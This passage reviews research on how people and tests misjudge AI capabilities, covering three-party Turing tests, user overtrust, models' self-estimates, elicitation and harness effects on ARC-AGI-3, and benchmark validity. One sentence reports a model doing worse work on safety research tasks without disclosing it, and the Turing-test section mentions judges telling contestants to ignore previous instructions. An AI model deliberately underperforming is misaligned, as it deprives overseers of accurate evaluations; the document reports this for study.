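Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game Turing proposed with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Judges who guessed at random would be right half the time. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if the judges did not reliably do better than that.

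Every language model was instructed to convince the judge that it was human, and was given facts about the game and some recent news. Some were also given the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table gives the share of games in which judges chose the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
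| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 beat the real person in nearly three games out of four with the persona, but lost about two out of three without it. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, so ranking the systems' abilities by these results would put a 2024 language model level with a program from 1966. In an earlier version of the test, judges talked to one partner at a time and took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time. That version was probably easier to pass, but the size of the difference suggests that GPT-4o's low score here had a lot to do with its instructions.

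Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models. Choosing the best prompt is fair for finding out what a model can do under suitable conditions, which is what Harding and Sharadin mean by a capability. The results also suggest a limit to that capability. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

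The judges relied mostly on how contestants conversed. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their choices by citing a contestant's writing style or how the conversation flowed. They were right more often when they typed something bizarre or told the contestant to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried either. They also did well when they picked a contestant as the human for not knowing something that any AI would know. Some judges picked ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

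Ignorance and rudeness therefore counted in a contestant's favour, just as Turing had expected deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to help a machine. The game measures how well a system matches what judges expect of a person. A pass is strong evidence that a model can impersonate someone in a short chat, which matters a good deal for fraud, but weak evidence of its ability in accounting, medicine or anything else the judges didn't ask about.

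A typical game contained only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new people from Prolific and a fixed length of 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Judges chose GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of games, LLaMA in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a test in Finnish, which 36 people completed in May 2026. With so few people, researchers could easily miss a modest ability to spot the machine.

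Judges have done better under other conditions. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players paired with a bot identified it 60% of the time. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogue, people correctly classified 84% of the conversations between a human and a machine, so passing in text evidently doesn't mean a machine will also pass in speech.

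### Whether news about AI changes what people value

Judges in the Turing test may have asked about feelings because they no longer thought that logic set people apart. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford, tested the related hypothesis that people who feel threatened by AI change their view of what makes someone human, much as people stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence after computers mastered it.

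*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments by Santoro and Monin, who listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the distinctive attributes. About 800 people then read an article. Half read about an "artificial intelligence revolution" and half read about trees. Everyone rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

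The people who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. The effect appeared again when Santoro and Monin merely told people that AI was improving. Their five studies included 5,111 people. They had also predicted that people who read about AI would play down the attributes humans share with it, but that did not happen. Those who had read about AI's achievements considered logic as essential to being human as the other readers did.

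This result only partly supports the AI effect. Unlike the people who gave up on chess, the readers kept logic and gave more weight to love and morality. The question was also about being human, not about intelligence, so someone could decide that love matters more than they had thought and still judge a machine's bookkeeping accurately. A rating made just after reading an article also can't show a lasting change of mind. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people will eventually get used to AI's advances and stop reacting this way.

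Comparison with machines can also lower people's opinion of each other. In the *AI-induced dehumanization* experiments, people who encountered AI with social and emotional skills saw it as having a more humanlike mind, and then judged real employees to be less human. The effect reversed when the AI had abilities that no person has. The effect seems to depend on the kind of ability people hear about, so a general message that AI is advancing probably won't have one predictable effect.

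### What people infer from a single answer

A more direct way to study misjudgement is to ask people what a system will get right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for how people revise these predictions after seeing a model answer a different question. A person's estimate of the probability that the model will answer question x correctly is b(x) at first, and b(x | x′) after they see how it answered question x′.

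People who are good at one task tend to be good at certain others, so inferring one ability from another works fairly well for them. A model's abilities are grouped differently, and Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics, with invented numbers, to show how this can make a better model less useful.

Suppose a user has 100 questions in arithmetic, 100 in single-variable calculus and 100 in multivariable calculus, which is normally more advanced than single-variable calculus. Model A can do only the arithmetic, while model B can do the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus. The user tries both, realises that A can do only arithmetic, and gives it those 100 questions, which it answers correctly. The user then sees B solve a multivariable problem, concludes that B can do mathematics, and gives it all 300 questions. B gets 200 right and 100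 wrong.

Model B can answer every question that A can, and 100 more. If each right answer is worth £1 and each wrong one costs £c, then A earns £100 and B earns £(200 − 100c), so B is the better choice only if a mistake costs less than £1. The user could also err in the opposite direction by watching B fail at single-variable calculus and never trying it on the harder subject, which would lose them 100 correct answers.

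To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements through Prolific, using questions from 79 subjects in standard tests. For most random pairs of questions, an answer to one did not change anyone's expectations about the other, since a correct answer about a television comedy is little evidence of ability in arithmetic. They therefore concentrated on pairs likely to change beliefs. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, it ranked the two correctly 81% of the time, so people's inferences follow a pattern.

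That pattern often misled people about Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model. Those who saw it calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. It also kept track of which footballers had swapped positions in one problem but failed on another with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models, using BERT to predict human judgements instead of collecting new ones. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers mattered equally. When mistakes mattered so much that a user would need to be 99% confident before relying on a model, GPT-4 matched them worst, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

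The evidence for that conclusion is thin. At the 99% setting, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong, so the scores mean roughly that people would have given GPT-4 a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, and Alpaca 61%. The researchers estimated these figures from 500 pairs of questions, so a gap of one percentage point could easily be random variation. The gap matters less than how high both figures are, which means that one answer gave people very little idea of which questions a model would get wrong.

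The people in this study also judged unnamed models from a single answer. Someone who uses the same system every day sees hundreds of answers and can learn that it is good at calculus and bad at counting. Vafa and colleagues expect people's inferences to change as they gain experience, and recommend repeating the survey over time.

### Why longer answers seem more reliable

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well users can judge an AI's answer by the explanation that usually comes with it. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most participants knew little about the harder subjects and had to rely on the text. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which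 users don't normally see.

Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models assigned the right one a higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about their reliability that people did not get from the explanations.

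People also overestimated how many answers were correct. This result is less reliable because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its selected questions right, so participants who expected a more ordinary set would have looked overconfident for that reason alone. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

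In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations were about 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a degree of certainty. People trusted the long explanations most and the bare replies least, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong with the long explanations (54%) than with the bare replies (57%).

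Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to this, though they did not test the idea. The people who rate models' replies tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so a model may learn from their ratings to sound convincing whether or not it is right.

When an explanation opened with "I am not sure", people lowered their estimates of how likely the answer was to be correct. The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's own probability, and people's estimates for these were considerably better. This was a simulation, since no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. Honest wording didn't help people choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to replace it. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled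 the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

In this experiment, people who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were no better than others at estimating the model's accuracy in it. In the Turing tests, judges who said they knew a lot about language models, or who often used chatbots, were no more accurate than the rest. But self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise, and a physicist who can check an explanation of physics doesn't need to judge it by its length. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting specialists in AI or psychology as judges, and giving judges practice with feedback. Experience with a tool doesn't guarantee accurate judgment either, since software developers have misjudged how much AI speeds up their own work.

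### Distrust of AI

The readers in the last experiment trusted the models too much. People can also trust a program too little given its record, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a survey in which 975 people rated 26 entities, some of them AI systems. On average, they rated the AI systems' agency, meaning abilities such as planning and acting, between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. They rated ChatGPT's capacity to feel pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's.

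Whether the first of these ratings was an error depends on what the respondents meant by "planning". If they meant producing a workable plan, they badly underrated chatbots, which can plan a week's travel and are far ahead of any ant, but they may have been right if they meant having purposes of one's own. The survey had no questions about whether AI would succeed at particular tasks, so its results can't distinguish a low opinion of what AI can do from a strict use of the word.

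People are often more favourable to AI when they judge the work itself. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, participants rated persuasive writing by human experts, by GPT-4 and by the two together. When they didn't know the source, they gave higher ratings to the pieces for which GPT-4 had produced the final text. When they did know, they showed a bias that was mainly a preference for human work rather than a penalty for AI. The study measured the perceived quality of short persuasive texts, not their accuracy. People also think less of someone who sends them a message they know AI wrote, though they show little suspicion if nobody mentions AI. That judgement is about the sender and may have nothing to do with how well they think AI can write.

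Vafa and colleagues found that people may also distrust AI because they react more to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Their model of human judgement put the average chance that people would revise their estimate of a system's ability at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This difference can be reasonable, because failing an easy task often reveals more than succeeding at it. But when an AI system fails at something easy for people, such as naming a colour, they become less confident that it can answer a hard chemistry question, and they may give up on it before trying the work it does well.

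### Whether models can judge themselves

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether language models can predict their own success. Models from three families were given 1,140 short programming tasks and asked, before trying each one, for the probability that they would succeed. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models were improving.

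In the next experiment, each model received a series of nine contracts, chosen so that it could fulfil about half of them. It could accept or decline each one, and it gained $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure. If the probability of success is p, accepting a contract earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, dollars on average. An estimate of 0.8 for p therefore implies an average gain of 60 cents, but if the true figure is 0.5, the average gain is zero.

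The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but they earned less than they could have because they overestimated their chances of success. Some learned from their results. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, cut back to accepting about half the contracts and its profits rose, even though its stated estimates fell only a little. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Every model was still overconfident after nine contracts, despite having failed half the tasks it had seen.

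Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for an estimate after each step of 500 software repairs, expecting the estimates to improve as a model got further into a long task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting gave no better estimates than the others.

These experiments used programming tasks and models released up to late 2025. In the first two, the researchers switched off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Later models may well estimate their own limits more accurately.

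*Human or Machine?* found that AI models were also poor judges of other machines. It compared nine models with human listeners at classifying spoken conversations. The models were right 45% of the time on average, and the best was right 63% of the time, compared with 73% for people. Several models labelled most of the conversations as purely human.

A model's estimates of its chance of success can still be useful if its user keeps a record of them and the results. If the model regularly estimates 80% but succeeds half the time, the user can learn to read 80% as 50%. But if its estimates are no higher for tasks it can do than for tasks it can't, this correction won't help the user choose which tasks to give it.

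## Tests that make a system look less able than it is

Since neither users nor models are good judges of what a model can do, researchers mostly rely on tests. A test can make its subject look more able than it is, as with Clever Hans, or less able, as with Piaget's infants. Psychologists worry about both errors when they study people, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models have worried almost entirely about the first, probably because they want to avoid anthropomorphism.

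### Auxiliary factors

An auxiliary factor is something other than the ability under test that affects the score, such as memory or the answer format. A student who knows the subject may fail an exam because of nerves. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror may ignore a mark on its face because it doesn't mind the mark. Millière and Rathkopf call overlooking such factors "auxiliary oversight". They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models.

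Some tests require a skill unrelated to the ability they are meant to measure. In 2024 Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models to choose the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", by answering 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often favoured the correct sentence more reliably than the answers did. To answer, a model had to report which sentence was better as well as be sensitive to the grammatical difference.

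A test can also leave the model too little computation, for example by making it answer at once instead of letting it write out its steps. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that can refine its internal state any number of times before it answers. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars to make lamps and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few rounds of refinement the model preferred "jars", and after more rounds it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks", although its weights and the question were the same.

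The remaining kind is interference inside the network. The small network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock had formed its general method before its scores on new sums fully reflected it, because sums it had memorised were still affecting its answers.

Anyone who blames a failure on an auxiliary factor needs evidence. The usual test is to remove the suspected factor, leave everything else alone and see whether the score rises.

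### Fair comparisons between people and machines

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone proposed three rules for comparing people and machines fairly. Researchers can give the machine limits like those of people, or give people limits like the machine's. Where an identical task would suit only one of them, researchers should give each a version that suits it. For example, an image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels that includes "zebra" and "crossing". A person who is free to answer "a striped blur" will look more able than the classifier, so a fair test would make the person choose from the same list.

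Unequal test conditions can make a model look less able than it is. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects when one clause sat inside another. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

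A dispute over letter puzzles is harder to settle. In these puzzles, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could match or beat the average person at them. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, saw the models' scores drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models of the time did badly without running code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the drop. If it does, the scores should recover when the models have a tool that does the counting. If not, Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion looks much stronger.

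### The dispute over grammar

In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked three OpenAI models and 80 people whether various sentences were grammatical. The people did better, especially at spotting ungrammatical sentences. The models answered yes too often and frequently changed their answers when asked again. Jennifer Hu and colleagues later compared the probabilities the models gave to the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of each sentence, and found that the models gave a higher probability to the grammatical version nearly every time.

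Dentella's team objected that people can judge a sentence without seeing another version of it. They looked for a cut-off probability that would separate the good sentences from the bad, but the best cut-off sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for another. The models had done about as badly when asked directly to judge the sentences.

That cut-off is a harsh test, because the probability of a sentence falls with every added word. If each word has a probability of 1 in 10, a five-word sentence has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a ten-word sentence 1 in 10 billion, whatever their grammar. Comparing two versions of the same sentence avoids this problem. But someone who wants a model to proofread a letter has only one version of each sentence, and needs an answer rather than a probability. The two sides had measured different abilities. The models could rank a good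 sentence above a faulty version of it, but could not reliably tell a user whether a sentence was good.

Even that failure was specific to certain models. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, when asked directly, gave more accurate judgements than people. Dentella's team replied that the test sentences were already online by then, so the newer models' training data might have included them.

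### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. It tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of working before they answer. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

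The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number grew. They also wrote less reasoning for the hardest puzzles, though they had room for more, and giving them the solution procedure barely helped. Many readers took this as proof that such models don't really reason.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that the models had to list every move but could write only a limited amount. If a move takes about ten tokens, the 8,191 moves for 13 discs take about 82,000 tokens, which is more than the 64,000 or so available. Another puzzle, in which people cross a river by boat, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would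 print the moves for 15 discs, and they wrote one successfully. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but the points about output length and impossible puzzles were sound.

These objections explain only the failures on the hardest puzzles. Models were already failing at ten discs, whose solution fits easily within the limit, and one failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves. The sudden fall in accuracy is still weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can be just as good at choosing each move and still fail far more often on longer puzzles. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and one wrong move spoils the answer, it will solve five discs 73% of the time (0.99³¹) but ten discs only about once in 30,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰²³).

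The experiment is therefore good evidence that those models could not reliably write out a thousand moves unaided. It provides little evidence about whether they could reason, and almost none about what an agent could do if it were allowed to write and run a program.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark of puzzle games provides the clearest recent example of a misleadingly low score. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games built to test Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The designers gave no instructions and avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

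Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had solved completely. This is what it means when it says people can solve 100% of the games. The foundation also counted the actions people took on each level and used a typical successful player as its baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for the level is (h/a)², up to a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. The foundation stops the run at five times the baseline, when finishing the level would earn only about 4%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

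Because this formula punishes wasted actions heavily, ordinary people don't get 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. Comparing a model's score with the claim that "people can solve 100%" makes the model look worse than it is.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The table shows how OpenAI's models scored over the rest of the year. ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games off the internet and uses them for its official scores.

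| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with two settings changed | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider's | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The low scores puzzled OpenAI because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The company reviewed the model's attempts and traced much of the trouble to how the harness handled the model's memory.

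### What each setting did to the model's memory

In the official harness that OpenAI examined, each turn worked roughly like this:

1. The harness sent the model the current screen as text, along with a record of earlier moves.
2. The model reasoned privately, then replied with an action and perhaps a brief note.
3. The harness kept the reply and threw away the private reasoning.
4. Once the whole conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

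The model could therefore see which key it had pressed ten moves earlier, but not the plan behind that choice. It had to work out the game again before every action. Later it lost the early moves as well, because the conversation had room for only about 42 screens of 4,096 cells each, at one character per cell. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 once took 37 actions just to finish the first level of a game.

OpenAI's first change, retained reasoning, kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation so that it could continue a plan it had already made. With the second, compaction, the software summarized the conversation when it grew too long instead of deleting text from it, so a rule learned on the first level could survive to the last. Together, the changes nearly tripled the score and cut the model's output to about a sixth, since the model no longer reinterpreted the whole game at every turn.

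OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result and tested only the public games, but ARC Prize later ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games and also found a large effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort in the standard harness, which let it carry forward whatever notes it chose to write. With the provider's adapter, which preserves private reasoning and uses compaction, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than its best score in the standard harness.

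With the standard harness, Astra also scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept. ARC Prize does not explain the difference, and it publishes only one run for each setting, so some of the difference may be chance.

The episode casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's study of 160 replays, attributed the low scores to three faults in the models. The models identified what a key did without working out the rule behind it, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and finished levels without learning from them. A harness that discards reasoning would help produce the third fault, but it is a less convincing explanation for the other two. Opus 4.7, for instance, finished the first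 level of one game with the false theory that a click teleported its character, and it retained that theory in the second level.

The models themselves also improved a great deal. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is the fair comparison between them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored with a different harness. These reports credited the model with the whole gain, though part of it came from the change of harness. The standard harness had already led people to underrate Sol, and using that low score as the baseline made them overrate the improvement from Sol to Astra.

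### Which score counts

ARC Prize defends the standard harness partly as a way to compare companies fairly. If every model gets the same minimal interface, a difference in scores can't come from one company's better software. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize responded this way to OpenAI's experiment in July. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to play the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

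The ARC Prize Foundation had another reason to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some using only three of the games, then tried them on others. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a score achieved with a specially engineered harness measures the ingenuity of the engineers. The result also shows that the text format was not what had stopped Opus, since it played the first game very well in that format.

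OpenAI argues that no test measures a model alone. Its models learn in training to build on their earlier private reasoning, and they do so in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. A harness that removes that reasoning therefore tests a product that hardly anyone uses. Any developer who uses OpenAI's programming interface can also choose the settings, which contain no information about the games.

That last point largely answers the worry about Duke's harness. According to Noqta, Chollet would similarly prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general-purpose settings that are open to all users. Firestone's rules also favour OpenAI here, because the human testers had no notepad but could remember their own plans from one move to the next.

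The 99.9% should count as evidence of what Astra can do, because ARC Prize has stated the conditions under which Astra achieved it. The 62.7% is a narrower but still useful measure of how well the model performs when it has to choose what to remember and write it down. That skill could matter in long projects where no provider's software does this automatically.

The choice of harness also affects comparisons between companies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports December results for three newer systems. In the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. With their providers' adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%, which reduced the gap between those two from 20.5 points to 2.5. ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of score separately and may publish both, which is the right solution as long as people quote the label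 with the score.

In the provider's adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This disproved, within the year, ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that even a system that solved the games would need much more trial and error than people, and so more actions. But Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. ARC Prize does not regard the result as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

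### How much effort a negative conclusion needs

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance. A failed test shows only that the system couldn't do the task with the elicitation used. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% accurately measured the model's performance in one harness, but it was far too low as an estimate of the best the model could do.

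Running more attempts doesn't correct for a faulty test setup. If a system fails 100 independent attempts in a row, its success rate is probably below 3%, because a system that succeeded 3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of failing them all. But that limit applies only to the prompts and settings the testers used. Another hundred attempts with the same faulty harness would give a more precise estimate of the success rate with that harness, but wouldn't show how well the model would do with a working one.

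Before concluding that a system cannot do something, testers should at least run it with the settings its developer recommends and give it the instructions and examples a person would get. They should check that the task has a solution and that a correct answer fits within the output limit. These checks would have caught the worst problems in the Apple experiment. They should also read some transcripts to see what went wrong. After that, they can keep adding time, computation and general tools until the score stops rising. GPT-5.6 Sol's score was still far from that point, since changing two settings could almost triple it.

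A control task can help rule out one explanation for a failure. In the letter puzzles, for example, testers could ask a model to count positions in the rearranged alphabet without solving any analogies. If it counts perfectly and still fails the analogies, trouble with counting doesn't explain the failure. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the network as the most direct check, though few users can do this with a commercial model.

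How hard testers should try to bring out a model's ability depends on what would happen if their conclusion were wrong. A bookkeeping firm can reasonably stop once it has tried as hard as its staff are ever likely to. A laboratory that wants to say its model cannot help someone build a weapon has to match the effort of a determined attacker, who may have months to work and may be able to retrain the model. A model may also work below its ability without disclosing it, as OpenAI reported in November 2026 after GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research tasks.

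### When help becomes the answer

Elicitation can go too far. To show this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of people who had solved them, with no contribution from the model. Duke's harness is less extreme because the model still had to play, but the researchers had designed its strategy around games they had seen.

A good way to tell whether a score comes from the model or the harness is to try the same help on tasks its designers have never seen. Retained reasoning passes this test easily, because it would be just as useful for reconciling accounts as for playing a game. Another check is to put a much weaker model in the same harness. If the score hardly changes, the harness accounts for most of it.

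The winning entries in the 2026 ARC Prize competition are harder to classify. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition agent built on an open model and compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent kept files of rules it had confirmed, rules it had ruled out and scripts it could reuse, and it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Nobody trained it on the test games, but Frieder designed it for games of this kind. The score is therefore evidence about the agent as a whole, and does not show that the open model would do as well in another agent.

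Tools that a model makes for itself count as its own work, unlike tools it is given. ARC Prize also ran Astra with the ability to write and execute code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to deal with combat and a third to predict the patrols. However, the comparison with people is no longer fair in this setup, because the human testers had no computer to program.

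The same distinction applies to the cooperative's accounts. Software that lets the system keep its working notes from January to December is ordinary office equipment. But if the software already contains the correct match for every payment, the system has no matching left to do.

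## Tests that make a system look more able than it is

Many tests subtly give away their answers, so anyone who takes the scores at face value will overrate the system. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's face.

### What Pfungst's controls showed

Hans also seemed able to read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. Observers first suspected that the trainer was deliberately signalling the answers, but Hans performed just as well when the trainer was away.

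Sending the trainer away was a good control for fraud, but not for a cue that every questioner gave without knowing it. Pfungst found that cue by varying what the questioner knew and whether the horse could see the questioner's face. Neither change made the sums harder, so a horse that could add would have answered correctly despite both. According to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Pfungst kept giving the cue even when he tried to suppress it. The horse had a real and unusual ability to read people.

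A pass is only good evidence of an ability if a system without the ability would probably fail. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a system can or can't do sums, and that an able system would pass a test 95% of the time. If a system that can't do sums would pass 5% of the time, then after a pass

P(able) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%.

If a cue or a leaked answer would let an incapable system pass 90% of the time, the same pass should raise the observer's confidence that the system is capable only from 50% to about 51% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)). Pfungst's controls worked by making the test hard to pass without arithmetic.

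### How a maths score becomes a claim about reasoning

A test with the wrong label can mislead people even when a system passes it fairly. This is a problem of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the ability it should represent, the task that stands in for that ability, and the scoring rule. The claims people base on the score can be much broader than the task.

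Descriptions of results on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021, can make a model look more able than it is. A typical problem asks how many pages someone writes in a year if they send a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, or 624. A model that solves 95% of these problems can do short word problems that take a few steps of basic arithmetic. If its developer calls this "mathematical reasoning", the claim seems to cover algebra and proofs, which the test doesn't contain. If a journalist shortens the phrase to "reasoning", readers may expect the model to find the flaw in a business plan, even though the only evidence is still the GSM8K score. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but ask for more clarity when people treat it as a test of "logical reasoning".

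Twenty-nine reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. At least 27% relied partly on data that was easy to get, such as exams written for people. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can handle harder numbers.

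These percentages describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. But the review probably doesn't overstate the problem much, because it left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. In 2024 Zhang, Da and colleagues, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked for this by having people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. A model that had learned to solve such problems should do equally well on both sets.

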